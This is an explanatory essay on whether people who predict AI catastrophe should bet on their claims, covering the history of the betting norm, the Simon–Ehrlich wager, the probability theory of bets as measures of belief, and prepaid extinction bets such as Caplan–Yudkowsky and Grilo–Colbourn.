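# Betting on AI risk as a test of sincerity, and reasons to decline

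## The idea that people should bet on what they claim

The betting norm is the rule that a person who states a belief about the future should be willing to bet on it. A small group of economists has promoted the norm for decades as a way to discourage loose talk, and some of them now press it on people who expect artificial intelligence to cause a catastrophe. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen urged AI pessimists to buy put options, contracts that gain value when the price of an asset falls below a set level. He gave little weight to the shares they already own, because someone who is totally wrong about the future can still earn a normal return on shares. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he wrote, referring to positions that profit when a price falls.

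A pessimist here is someone who gives a high probability to AI killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that machines much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. Others give lower figures, some nearer one in ten. An optimist is someone who bets against such a catastrophe, though they may well expect AI to upend the economy. The demands for bets come chiefly from Cowen and Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University. Caplan likes a personal wager with a named opponent and a settlement date, and he has one with Yudkowsky about the end of the world, while Cowen wants to see positions in financial markets. By September 2026, Cowen's challenge was familiar enough that the journalist Matthew Yglesias answered it in a readers' mailbag without being asked (Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive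 a downtick in A.I*).

### Credence, odds and stake

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. The stake is the sum each side will lose if the bet goes against them, and the odds are the ratio between the two stakes. Suppose a woman has a credence of 75% that a bill will pass this year. At odds of 3 to 1 she puts up $30 against an opponent's $10. Three times in four she expects to win $10, and one time in four to lose $30:

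0.75 × $10 − 0.25 × $30 = $0

So 75% is the break-even probability of this bet, the credence at which its expected value to her is zero. With a credence of 90% she would expect to gain $6 on average, and with 60% to lose $6. In general, a person who stakes *a* to win *b* breaks even at a credence of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The case for betting on what you claim rests on expected profit. If someone says a bill is 90% likely to pass but declines a bet that would be favorable at that probability, she is turning down money she should expect to make. This assumes that the loser will pay and that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the bill passes. Those assumptions are reasonable for a bet on a bill, but much less so for a bet on human extinction.

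### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Advocates of the norm most like to cite a bet on the price of metals. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich became famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968). In it he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve within a decade, as Demsas recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026). He also expected population growth to make raw materials scarce and therefore expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought that people would respond to high prices by finding new supplies and substitutes, which would bring prices back down. He challenged Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and bet on their prices.

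Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) sets out the terms. The two sides notionally bought $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices and compared the inflation-adjusted value in September 1990. Simon would pay any increase in the basket's total value, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease. A 24% fall in copper, for example, added $48 to what Ehrlich owed. The payment grew with the size of the price change, so the bet had no odds in the ordinary sense. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

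All five metals became cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60%. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07. According to *The Bet*, Weeks's review of the historian Paul Sabin's book on the wager, the cheque came with a sheet of metal prices but no note.

Simon's admirers took the cheque as proof that he was right about scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, priced the same basket of metals over all 99 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. The decade the two men happened to pick was among the fifteen worst for anyone holding the metals.

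That result depends on how prices are measured. In *Luck or insight* (2020), Pooley and Tupy measured them by the hours a blue-collar worker must work to buy the basket, and extended the data to 2019. By that measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year periods. The original contract would have cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the settlement date, and when Pooley and Tupy drop the war years, Simon's share rises to 69.9%. But in *Better lucky than good* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski concluded that Ehrlich would have been expected to win more often than not if he had chosen his basket more carefully. All these percentages are less reliable than they look, because neighbouring ten-year periods share nine of their ten years. A century of prices therefore holds only about ten separate trials.

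Ritchie thinks the bet was a poor test from the start. Both men had theories about the long run, but they bet on a single decade, in which a recession or a war could move metal prices more than scarcity did. She still sides with Simon, on other evidence. The world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and the prices of the five metals have barely changed. She also finds it odd that Ehrlich agreed to bet on metals when so much of his work was about food. Ehrlich was badly wrong, since the mass famines he forecast did not come, but his losing the bet is weak evidence of that.

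Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets, on trends such as carbon dioxide levels and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined, saying it was as if he had predicted better athletic performances and they wanted to bet on the condition of the track. He would have lost most of the fifteen, but according to an appraisal that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, he would clearly have won on measures of human welfare such as calories per person and life expectancy. Sabin told NPR (2014) that he wondered whether the original wager had harmed the environmental debate by helping to frame it as a contest between certain catastrophe and no problem at all.

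### Nate Silver's offer

The most public example of this norm came in the last days of the 2012 American presidential election. Nate Silver, a statistician whose polling blog appeared at the *New York Times*, put Barack Obama's chance of re-election at 73.6%, and raised it to 80.9% by 2 November. Joe Scarborough, a television host and former Republican congressman, said that anybody who thought the race was anything but a toss-up was an ideologue and a joke. Silver replied by offering him a bet on Twitter (reproduced in Rieder 2012, *Score This One for Nate Silver*). Scarborough would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would do so if Mitt Romney won. Silver later raised the stake to $2,000.

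Margaret Sullivan, the public editor (in-house critic) of the *Times*, objected to Silver's offer. In passages quoted in The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, she granted that Silver had the better argument about probabilities. But she wrote that the offer helped critics who wanted to portray him as a partisan trying to sway the outcome, and she thought it was inappropriate for a *Times* journalist.

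Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, answered her there in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. He took her worry to be that a bet gives a forecaster an interest in who wins. He argued that a well-designed bet avoids this, because Silver didn't have to bet on Obama. Silver's model implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, and at those odds an honest forecaster should accept either side of a modest bet. If Silver believed Obama had a 75% chance, staking $30 on Obama to win $10 and staking $10 on Romney to win $30 each had an expected value of zero. Tabarrok suggested tossing a coin to choose the side. Better still, he thought, the *Times* could bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and not tell him which until after the election.

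Tabarrok calls a bet a "tax on bullshit" because it costs people who say what they do not believe more than it costs honest speakers. A willingness to bet is therefore a sign of honest belief.

Letting a coin toss decide which side Silver takes gives him less reason to publish honest odds than Tabarrok supposed. Suppose Silver had published 75% while privately believing 60%. In a bet at 3 to 1, with $30 staked against $10, he would expect to lose $6 on the Obama side and gain $6 on the Romney side. A coin toss between the two averages zero, the same as if he had published his real belief. Honest odds would still give him the smallest swings, which matters if he dislikes risk, but that is a weak incentive at modest stakes. The incentive is much stronger when the critic chooses the side, because a critic who suspects exaggeration will take Romney and leave Silver with the side he expects to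 lose money on.

Silver's actual offer was even further from Tabarrok's ideal, because he had chosen his side and offered even odds. If the race was a toss-up, as Scarborough had said, each man was equally likely to pay. If Silver's 80.9% forecast was right, Scarborough had about a four in five chance of paying. A forecaster who privately put the chance at 60% would also have had reason to offer this bet, so it tested Scarborough's claim much more than Silver's.

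### Caplan's oath and Hanson's markets

Caplan turned the norm into a personal code a few months before the Silver affair. The central promise of Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012) is "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." The oath-taker also promises to give a probability whenever asked, to state any reservations when making the bet rather than after losing it, to pay promptly, and never to shame a losing opponent. Caplan ended by estimating a 3% chance that something in the oath was wrong.

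The middle option, to refine, makes the oath milder than it first sounds. Cowen had complained that an obligation to bet would be a tax on ideas, and that a scholar's investments are the real bets. Caplan replied in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the norm taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer good criticism. He also argued that an index fund is a bet on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and much else at once, while a personal bet can isolate a single question. In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021), he wrote that to win a bet he needs to know one disputed fact and can ignore the thousand other things that move the stock market. Cowen had resisted the betting norm, but his challenge to the AI pessimists is less of a reversal than it might seem, because he was already treating portfolios as the bets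 that count.

Robin Hanson, also an economist at George Mason, had made a more ambitious case much earlier, in *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990). He complained that universities reward scholars for being popular and telling a good story rather than for being right. He proposed setting up public betting markets on disputed scientific questions and using the odds to measure expert opinion. Scholars would have to "put up or shut up", backing their claims with at least token bets. A similar challenge dates from around 1651, when chemical physicians whom the medical establishment had shut out of teaching offered to divide several hundred patients by lot between themselves and the orthodox doctors, count the funerals on each side, and bet 300 florins on the result.

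Hanson's main example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a small bet on his theory, staking one unit to win four, which would have implied at least a 20% chance that it would be vindicated. To lower that public figure, his opponents would have had to bet enough money against him, since ignoring or ridiculing him would have left it unchanged.

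Hanson later asked why so few social circles bet on their claims when the habit looks so useful. His answers, in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* on Overcoming Bias, are mostly about manners. An offer to bet can look confrontational or greedy, and it can suggest that the speaker cares too much about a topic everyone else was discussing casually.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Caplan, defending Tabarrok and Hanson on Econlib in July 2013, wrote that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and to work out who is right. A bet tests sincerity when someone offers or accepts it, because the speaker is choosing whether to risk anything on the claim, but it does not test accuracy until it settles.

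A person can bet sincerely and still be wrong. Ehrlich chose the metals and bet his own money, and nobody who knows the story doubts that he meant what he said, but he lost. A reader who argued with Hanson on Overcoming Bias gave the example of an engineer who bets that a circuit will work. The bet shows at most that the engineer is confident. Whether that confidence is evidence about the circuit depends on how often this engineer's circuits work.

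Even so, a single settled bet is weak evidence of accuracy. A Romney win in 2012 would not have proved Silver's forecast wrong, since events with a 19% chance happen about one time in five. Caplan accepts this, and in *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, he compares one bet to one tennis match, which the weaker player may win by luck, and a long betting record to a tennis ranking. Someone guessing on even-chance bets will win ten out of ten about once in a thousand tries.

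Nobody can build up a record of that kind on human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to judge the forecaster. Each year that people survive is slight evidence against those who expected extinction, but a pessimist who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by some date also gives an 80% chance of being alive then and looking mistaken. When Caplan or Cowen asks such a person to bet, the answer can immediately provide evidence only about the person's sincerity.

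## What accepting or refusing a bet reveals about belief

Philosophers of probability were using bets to measure belief decades before Simon and Ehrlich argued about metals. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in 1930, wanted to give a clear meaning to the statement that someone is 70% sure of something. Donald Gillies's textbook chapter *The subjective theory* reviews the options Ramsey considered. No instrument exists that can read degrees of belief through the skull. Asking people how strongly they feel a belief doesn't work either, because they hold their firmest beliefs with almost no feeling. Gillies gives the example of eating a slice of bread, which he does without any feeling of conviction that it will nourish rather than poison him. Ramsey concluded that the strength of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. Bets are convenient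 to study because their odds are numerical, and he thought it "fundamentally sound" to propose a bet and find the lowest odds a person will accept. In his view people bet all their lives, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run.

Ramsey also knew how the measurement could go wrong. An extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. Some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others hate it, and the offer may itself change a person's opinion. Tiny stakes help with the first problem, but people may then not bother to think about the bet. Ramsey's remedy was to measure the stakes in utility, meaning how much a person values an outcome, instead of in money. According to *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019), this requires that the person rank gambles by their expected utility and that the observer already know that person's utilities. Someone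 who challenges a stranger to a bet on the internet doesn't know the stranger's utilities.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had the same idea independently and kept the stakes in money. In the version Gillies gives, a psychologist asks Mr B for a number *q*, his betting quotient on some event. After he names it, she chooses a stake *S*, which must be small compared with his wealth. Mr B pays her *qS* and receives *S* if the event happens. If his real credence is *p*, his expected gain is (*p* − *q*)*S*. The psychologist can make *S* negative, which puts him on the other side of the bet, so he risks an expected loss whenever *q* differs from *p*. De Finetti had his students do this for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best.

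A public challenge to bet is a much cruder measure of belief. The challenger picks the question, the side and the odds, and the other person can only say yes or no. Even if all of Ramsey's conditions hold, a yes shows only that the person's credence is at least the break-even probability, and a no shows that it is at most that. A pessimist who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe has good reason to refuse a bet that breaks even at 30%. A refusal is evidence against her sincerity only if the bet was favorable at her stated probability.

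Risk aversion also makes it harder to infer a belief from a bet, by an amount that depends on the stake. Take a man with $1,000 who values each doubling of his wealth equally, a common assumption in economics. For an even-money bet of $10 to be worth taking, he must believe his chance of winning is above 50.25%, barely more than the 50% that the odds imply. For a $500 bet, the threshold is 63%. *Subjective Bayesian Beliefs* (Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) repeated a classic experiment on how people revise their beliefs, and found that allowing for risk aversion significantly changed the conclusions about where people had gone wrong.

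### How much a refusal should count

Under Bayes' rule, how far an observer should change a credence in a claim depends on how much more common the evidence is when the claim is true than when it is false. Here the claim is that a person sincerely believes what she says about the future, and the evidence is that she refuses a bet that would look favorable to her if she did.

In a hypothetical example, an observer thinks that 80 out of 100 people who state a certain belief are sincere, and that 70% of the sincere people and 95% of the insincere people would refuse to bet on it. Then 56 sincere and 19 insincere people would refuse, so a refusal lowers the observer's credence that a person is sincere from 80% to about 75% (56 of 75). Of the 25 people who would accept, 24 are sincere, so an acceptance raises that credence from 80% to 96%.

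How much a refusal reveals about belief depends heavily on how often sincere people refuse. The table keeps the starting credence at 80% and the refusal rate of insincere people at 95%.

| Share of sincere people who refuse | Credence in sincerity after a refusal | Credence in sincerity after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 99% |
| 20% | 46% | 98% |
| 50% | 68% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | 96% |
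| 90% | 79% | 89% |

In a 2021 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that people who turn down every bet are aware, "deep down", of their own ignorance. This follows only if people who know what they are talking about nearly always accept bets. When a reader asked on Twitter in 2013 why the advocates of betting didn't bet more, Caplan replied that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth" (Econlib 2013). His experience is good evidence that refusals are common, but much weaker evidence that the people refusing are wrong or insincere, because he would have had the same trouble if most sincere people also disliked betting.

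Nobody seems to have measured how often sincere people refuse bets, but there are hints that the rate is high. Long Bets is a website where people post predictions and stake money for charity on them. For *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen searched the site and found about 41 open bets that he expected to be profitable to take. The predictors accepted few or none of his counter-offers, even though they had chosen to publish their predictions on a betting site. He blamed the site's rules, which allow only even odds and pay no return on money that may be tied up for years. Other people object to betting itself. *Accepting Betting* (2013) is by a writer who had avoided bets for Quaker reasons before he decided to allow himself some. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib, compares the demand to bet with schoolboys daring a friend to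 pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid when he won't.

Repeated refusals add less evidence when they share a cause. If each refusal were independent, five in a row would take the observer in the first example from 80% down to 46%. But someone who refuses on religious grounds will refuse all five for the same reason, so the observer learns almost nothing from the last four. If someone bets happily on football and elections but declines to bet on her central claim, her refusal is more informative, because a general dislike of betting can't explain it.

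A reader of Econlib (2016) argued that if someone's confidence in a claim is too weak to overcome her aversion to risking a little money, it is too weak to justify restricting other people's freedom. This is a fair objection to someone who wants new laws but refuses a favorable bet only because she dislikes risk. It is less persuasive when the harm in question is very large, because whether to act depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. A town can reasonably pay for defences against a flood it thinks only 5% likely, and a resident who supports the spending need not be willing to bet that the flood will come.

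### Bets as hedges

The argument so far has treated accepting a bet as strong evidence of belief, which the economist Noah Smith disputed in a blog post, *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He says people make the "Fundamental Error of Risk" when they look at the risk and return of a single asset instead of the whole portfolio. A bet is also an asset, and its risk depends mainly on what else its owner holds. People buy hedges, which are bets or other assets held because they pay out when the rest of the owner's affairs go badly, even against events they think unlikely.

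Consider a bet in which the bettor stakes $100 to win $900 if inflation goes above 5%. The odds alone imply a break-even probability of 10%. A retired woman gives high inflation a 6% chance, but it would halve the value of her savings, and each dollar would then be worth about twice as much to her. Counting her winnings double, the bet is worth

0.06 × $900 × 2 − 0.94 × $100 = $14

and she should take it. A landowner thinks high inflation much more likely, at 15%, but it would double his wealth and make each extra dollar worth about half as much to him:

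0.15 × $900 × ½ − 0.85 × $100 = −$17.50

The man should refuse the bet. An observer who saw only the two answers would conclude that the woman is more worried about inflation, when in fact he is. Their true break-even probabilities are about 5% for her and 18% for him. The same adjustment becomes extreme for a bet on human extinction, because the winnings are worth nothing to someone who is dead.

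Smith's own example was a pair of bets on American inflation. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, gave him odds of 50 to 1 against inflation going above 5%. Smith then gave Patrick Chovanec, who bet on high inflation, odds of only 25 to 1. *Betting odds* (2015), a set of notes on the arithmetic, treats Smith's stake with DeLong as an unknown. If Smith and Chovanec each staked $10, then with high inflation Smith would win $500 from DeLong and owe Chovanec $250. With low inflation he would lose $10 to DeLong and win $10 from Chovanec. He could gain $250 and could not lose anything, whatever he thought about inflation.

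The real stakes were smaller and the terms more detailed. DeLong (2014), in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, wrote that he would owe Smith a dinner at a Berkeley pizzeria plus 49 times the cost of Smith's meal, but only if core inflation went above 5% over some twelve-month period before late July 2015 while unemployment averaged at least 6%. Smith was therefore fully covered only if his bet with Chovanec had the same unemployment condition.

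Tabarrok accepted the example but doubted that it was typical. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* he wrote that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily." Smith needed a second person willing to take the opposite side at different odds, and for most questions there is no such person. Tabarrok had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and no market exists for offsetting a bet like that. Election bets are easier to hedge. When Caplan had money on the 2016 presidential race, a commenter on Econlib (2016) pointed out that betting markets put Ted Cruz at 14%, so $8.14 would buy a contract paying $58.14 if Cruz won, which Caplan could have used as a hedge. Accepting a bet is therefore most informative when the question is obscure and the bettor has no other stake in the answer.

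### The dispute over portfolios

If a bet makes sense only as part of a portfolio, perhaps observers should study the portfolio. Cowen had held something like this view since 2009, when a reader asked him about Paul Krugman's refusal to bet Greg Mankiw, another prominent economist, over the Obama administration's growth forecasts. In his answer, Marginal Revolution's *Must you bet your views?* (2009), he complained about a tax on ideas and added the practical worry that a blogger who writes about hundreds of topics may face hundreds of people who want to bet. He saw nothing wrong with turning them all down as a policy.

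In the same post, though, Cowen said that he buys and holds a diversified portfolio, which does not necessarily reflect his views on any given day. Caplan focused on this kind of inertia. He published the basic facts of his finances on Econlib (2009) and asked readers what he was betting on. He saved about 30% of his after-tax income, paid off a fixed-rate mortgage as slowly as he could, and kept all his liquid savings in international share index funds. Some readers thought he was betting against a global catastrophe or hyperinflation. One thought he expected inflation to outpace his mortgage rate. Another said his foreign shares might mean that he expected the dollar to fall or America to grow slowly, or that he was merely hedging against an American collapse. The exercise supports Caplan, because the readers had unusually full information and still could not tell his beliefs from his precautions.

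Caplan's explanation, in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, is mental accounting, the habit of treating different sums of money and decisions separately. Someone betting on inflation thinks about it more than someone choosing a pension fund, who may give it only a passing thought. On this view, Smith's argument may describe professional investors, but most people do not consider the rest of their wealth when they make a $50 bet.

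Cowen replied that it was odd for Caplan to look for people's true beliefs in very small bets, since Caplan's own theory of "rational irrationality" holds that people become more rational the more their own errors hurt them. He also pointed out on Marginal Revolution that if people rarely adjust their portfolios, a wide range of portfolios must be about equally acceptable to them, and a small bet will not take them outside that range. They can therefore bet to express an attitude, much as a fan supports a team. To find out what a person really thinks, Cowen would look at whom they married, how they spend their money and how they use their time, "the most important portfolio of them all."

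By that broad standard, a researcher who gives up a better-paid career to work on preventing an AI catastrophe has staked far more than Caplan usually does. But a career also brings status and friends, so Caplan could object, as he does about index funds, that the choice is consistent with too many different beliefs.

The two men also disagree about whether real knowledge should make people rich. Caplan says Cowen's strongest argument is to ask why anyone with such foresight doesn't own a successful hedge fund. On Econlib in August 2020, Caplan answered by imagining someone who had learned in March 2020 exactly what would happen to output, unemployment and coronavirus deaths in every country. With this knowledge, Caplan would have predicted that share prices would fall by at least two-thirds and stay low. By August they had almost fully recovered, so trading on that prediction could have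 ruined him despite his perfect knowledge of the economy.

The following January, he added that a person may be right that unemployment will fall to 4% and still have no reason to buy shares, because investors already expect the same and the price reflects it. One of his readers answered that in this case the person has no insight beyond the market's, and a bet won from a friend proves only that the friend was badly informed. That is a reasonable doubt about the bettor's expertise but not about their sincerity, since someone can sincerely expect 4% unemployment and own no shares. Cowen's challenge over AI, however, is aimed at people who say that investors are badly wrong, and they can't argue that the price already reflects their view.

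Tabarrok's view is between the two but closer to Caplan's. Portfolios could reveal beliefs completely only if trading were free and there were an asset for every possible future. There are far more possible futures than assets. Eli Dourado builds on this in *Some points on betting*. A personal bet is a new asset that is hard to put together from existing ones, so it lets a person express a belief that the stock market doesn't price. Dourado also thinks that the prospect of winning should often outweigh the drawbacks of betting, so a refusal is still some evidence of what a person believes. That is compatible with the small drop from 80% to 75%.

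Dourado gives Cowen more credit on the complaint about a tax on ideas. He writes that a betting norm probably pushes people to repeat conventional views so that nobody will ask them to bet, and that some badly founded claims turn out to be true. In The American Prospect's *Pundit Accountability Project*, the journalist Ezra Klein also worries that there might be fewer false ideas but also fewer brilliant ones. Caplan wants some of this silence. He argues in Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets* that frivolous thinkers vastly outnumber serious ones, and that the norm lets the serious ones hear each other. Hanson's example of Wegener suggests a partial answer to Cowen. A scholar with a strange idea can ask for long odds without pretending to be certain, though someone still has to offer those odds.

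### Why an offer can be a warning

Brad Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* describes the opponent in the philosophers' setup as cunning but without any information about the world that the bettor lacks. Real opponents often have such information. A commenter on Caplan's 2021 post recalled making three or four bets with his brother as a teenager, feeling completely sure each time, and losing all of them. He lost less than $10 in total and learned that when his brother was willing to bet, his brother was probably right.

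Adverse selection is economists' term for the problem that the people most eager to make a deal tend to know something that makes it bad for the other side. Suppose a woman thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and someone offers her a bet on it that breaks even at 60%. She assumes that half of the people who might approach her have no special knowledge and would offer the bet regardless, while the other half know the answer and would offer it only if the claim were false. An offer is then twice as likely if the claim is false, so by Bayes' rule her credence should fall from 70% to 54%. That is below the break-even point, so she should decline, even though she was sincere when she said 70%.

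*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) takes this reasoning to its limit. Its abstract worked example can be retold as a bet on a harvest. Ann and Ben consider a $1 bet at even odds, which Ann wins if the harvest is good and Ben wins if it is bad. The crop is in one of five states, and Ann and Ben each have a report that narrows down which.

| State of the crop | Chance of this state | Chance of a good harvest in it | Ann's report | Ben's report |
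|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The true state is 3. Ann learns from her report that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks a good harvest is two-thirds likely. Ben learns from his that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks a bad harvest is two-thirds likely. If they reason no further, both are happy to bet.

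But Ben would never bet in state 1, because he would know that a good harvest was 80% likely. If Ann's report is "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the state must be 2, where Ann will probably lose, so she should refuse whenever she has that report. Likewise, Ann would never bet in state 5, so Ben should refuse whenever his report is "4 or 5". Ann, whose report is "3 or 4", can therefore work out that Ben would refuse in state 4. If he accepts, the state is 3 and her chance of winning is exactly half. The bet is then worth nothing to her, and she will decline it if she dislikes risk even slightly.

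Under the general theorem, private information alone never gives such people a reason to trade if they dislike risk, had already made every mutually beneficial trade before the information arrived, and agree on how to interpret it. It must also be common knowledge that each finds the deal acceptable, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Milgrom and Stokey note that a colleague called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

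Optimists and pessimists about AI do not meet these conditions. They have not already traded on their earlier differences, and they disagree about what the evidence means, so the theorem does not rule out bets between them. An offer to bet is still evidence, but how strong depends on the question. An economist who offers to bet against human extinction is unlikely to have private information that humanity will survive. If he offers a bet on next year's score on a technical test, and wrote the terms himself, a pessimist has more reason to wonder whether he knows something relevant that the pessimist does not.

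Declining a bet because of adverse selection also commits a person to lowering her stated probability. If the offer lowers the woman's credence from 70% to 54%, she should say so, and Caplan's oath calls for this when it allows people to refine their words. Someone who turns down the bet because the other side may know better, but keeps saying 70%, has let that possibility affect only her decision about the money.

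### Small stakes

Most personal bets between commentators are for modest sums. David Henderson, an economist who blogs alongside Caplan, wrote on Econlib (2011) that he had bet a former student $100 that inflation would stay below 7%, and that he usually bet his students $20 or less. He bet them mainly for fun, and secondly to get them to pay more careful attention.

Bets of this size are a cheap way to buy a reputation for conviction. Take a commentator who publicly gives some event a 20% chance and privately thinks it 5% likely. Someone offers him a bet that matches his public figure, in which he stakes $20 to win $80. His expected result is

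0.05 × $80 − 0.95 × $20 = −$15

and $15 is very little to pay if his readers admire him for putting money on his words. If 20% of insincere people reasoned this way and accepted, instead of the 5% assumed earlier, an acceptance would raise the observer's credence in sincerity from 80% to only 86%. The refusal of a small bet is weak evidence too, because the person gives up only a few dollars of expected profit, which may be less than it is worth to her to avoid the correspondence.

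Even so, small stakes can change what people say. Tabarrok regards this as an empirical finding that Cowen's theory ignores, and *Accepting Betting* cites an experiment that supports him. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013), 795 people answered factual questions on subjects such as the 2008 presidential election. Those with something at stake gave less biased answers, though not more accurate ones. A small payment apparently stopped some people from giving the answer that flattered their party. It would probably have less effect on a well-known commentator who has spent years defending a position, because his reputation is worth far more to him than the stake.

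A larger stake would make pretence more expensive, but it would bring back the problem Ramsey wanted to avoid by keeping stakes small. The man with $1,000 needed to be only slightly more than 50% confident to bet $10, but 63% confident to bet $500. Gillies recommends a stake large enough to make a person think but too small to damage him financially. He assumes that the person is cooperating with a psychologist who wants to measure his beliefs, but most people don't feel cooperative towards an opponent who has just challenged them in public.

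## How bets on human extinction are written and enforced

Suppose a woman gives human extinction by 2030 a 99% chance. Someone offers her an ordinary bet in which she stakes $10 to win $1,000, and the loser pays after the deadline. If humanity survives, she loses $10. If it doesn't, her opponent is dead and so is she. Her expected result is

0.99 × $0 − 0.01 × $10 = −$0.10

Longer odds don't make this bet worth taking, and a higher credence in extinction only makes the expected loss smaller. Sincere and insincere pessimists should both turn it down, so an observer can't tell from a refusal whether a pessimist is sincere.

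One way around the problem is to trade something that is useful in a disaster. *Bets on an Extreme Future* recounts Hanson's suggestion of a market in tickets to a survival shelter, whose price would presumably rise as people grew more worried. Fox thought the idea was limited, because a ticket has value only if a shelter helps against the disaster in question, the holder has time to reach it, and the people at the door still honour tickets. If machines much smarter than people set out to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, a shelter would probably not help.

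The usual solution is a prepaid extinction bet, in which the optimist pays the pessimist at the start and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity is still alive on a set date. Even if the pessimist is right, she can use the money in the time that is left, though she gains nothing from any she hasn't used by the deadline. A reader of one such bet called it a certain loss for the pessimist because she must either repay the money or die, but this overlooks what she can do with it before the deadline.

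### Four agreements

Caplan announced the best-known prepaid extinction bet on Econlib in January 2017. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 1 January 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* reproduces the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote.

Under those terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky wins if none are and an AI outside human control is using most of the resources humanity might have used in space for purposes of little human value. If someone deliberately ends the world with an AI that obeys him, Caplan formally wins, though he would probably be unable to collect. Neither man can dispute the result by arguing that the world is a simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving everyone. If the official price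 index becomes unreliable, they will agree on another.

Yudkowsky conceded a lot by agreeing to lose if anyone survived. Caplan would win even if AI took permanent control but left some people alive, an outcome many pessimists also fear. Someone who expects humanity to lose power but not die out has good reason to refuse these terms.

The terms also provide for the death of either man. A commenter on Fox's post had pointed out that a personal bet on extinction before 2040 is a bet that either humanity or the bettor will die before then. A sick bettor could profit by dying before that date. Yudkowsky therefore agreed to pay Caplan's heirs if necessary, and his own main heir takes on the debt if they inherit more than $200 from him.

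Yudkowsky also asked Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save it. The request was a joke, but it describes a motive for betting that is unrelated to the odds.

Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a much larger agreement, after Grilo approached Colbourn. Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal charities did more good. He put the chance of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, thought artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom.

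Under the bet described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000 in January 2028 to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. The two men adjust this sum for inflation using American consumer prices, although it is in euros. If Grilo dies first, the money goes to the charity he last named, which at the time was The Humane League.

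Colbourn made a similar arrangement the next year with a donor who uses the forum username bruce. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes the arrangement. The donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn separately promised two gifts in return, provided that more than a billion biological humans were alive when each fell due. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would therefore cancel the debt, whereas under Caplan's terms the survivors would still owe Caplan.

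Colbourn then made a bet with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) wrote that he had paid Colbourn $250 on the terms Yudkowsky accepted, and that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him in nine years.

| Agreement | Optimist's payment | Pessimist's repayment, before inflation adjustment | Condition for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 on 1 January 2030 | AI has not ended the world |
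| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 to PauseAI | €20,000 in January 2028 | Colbourn or an heir is alive |
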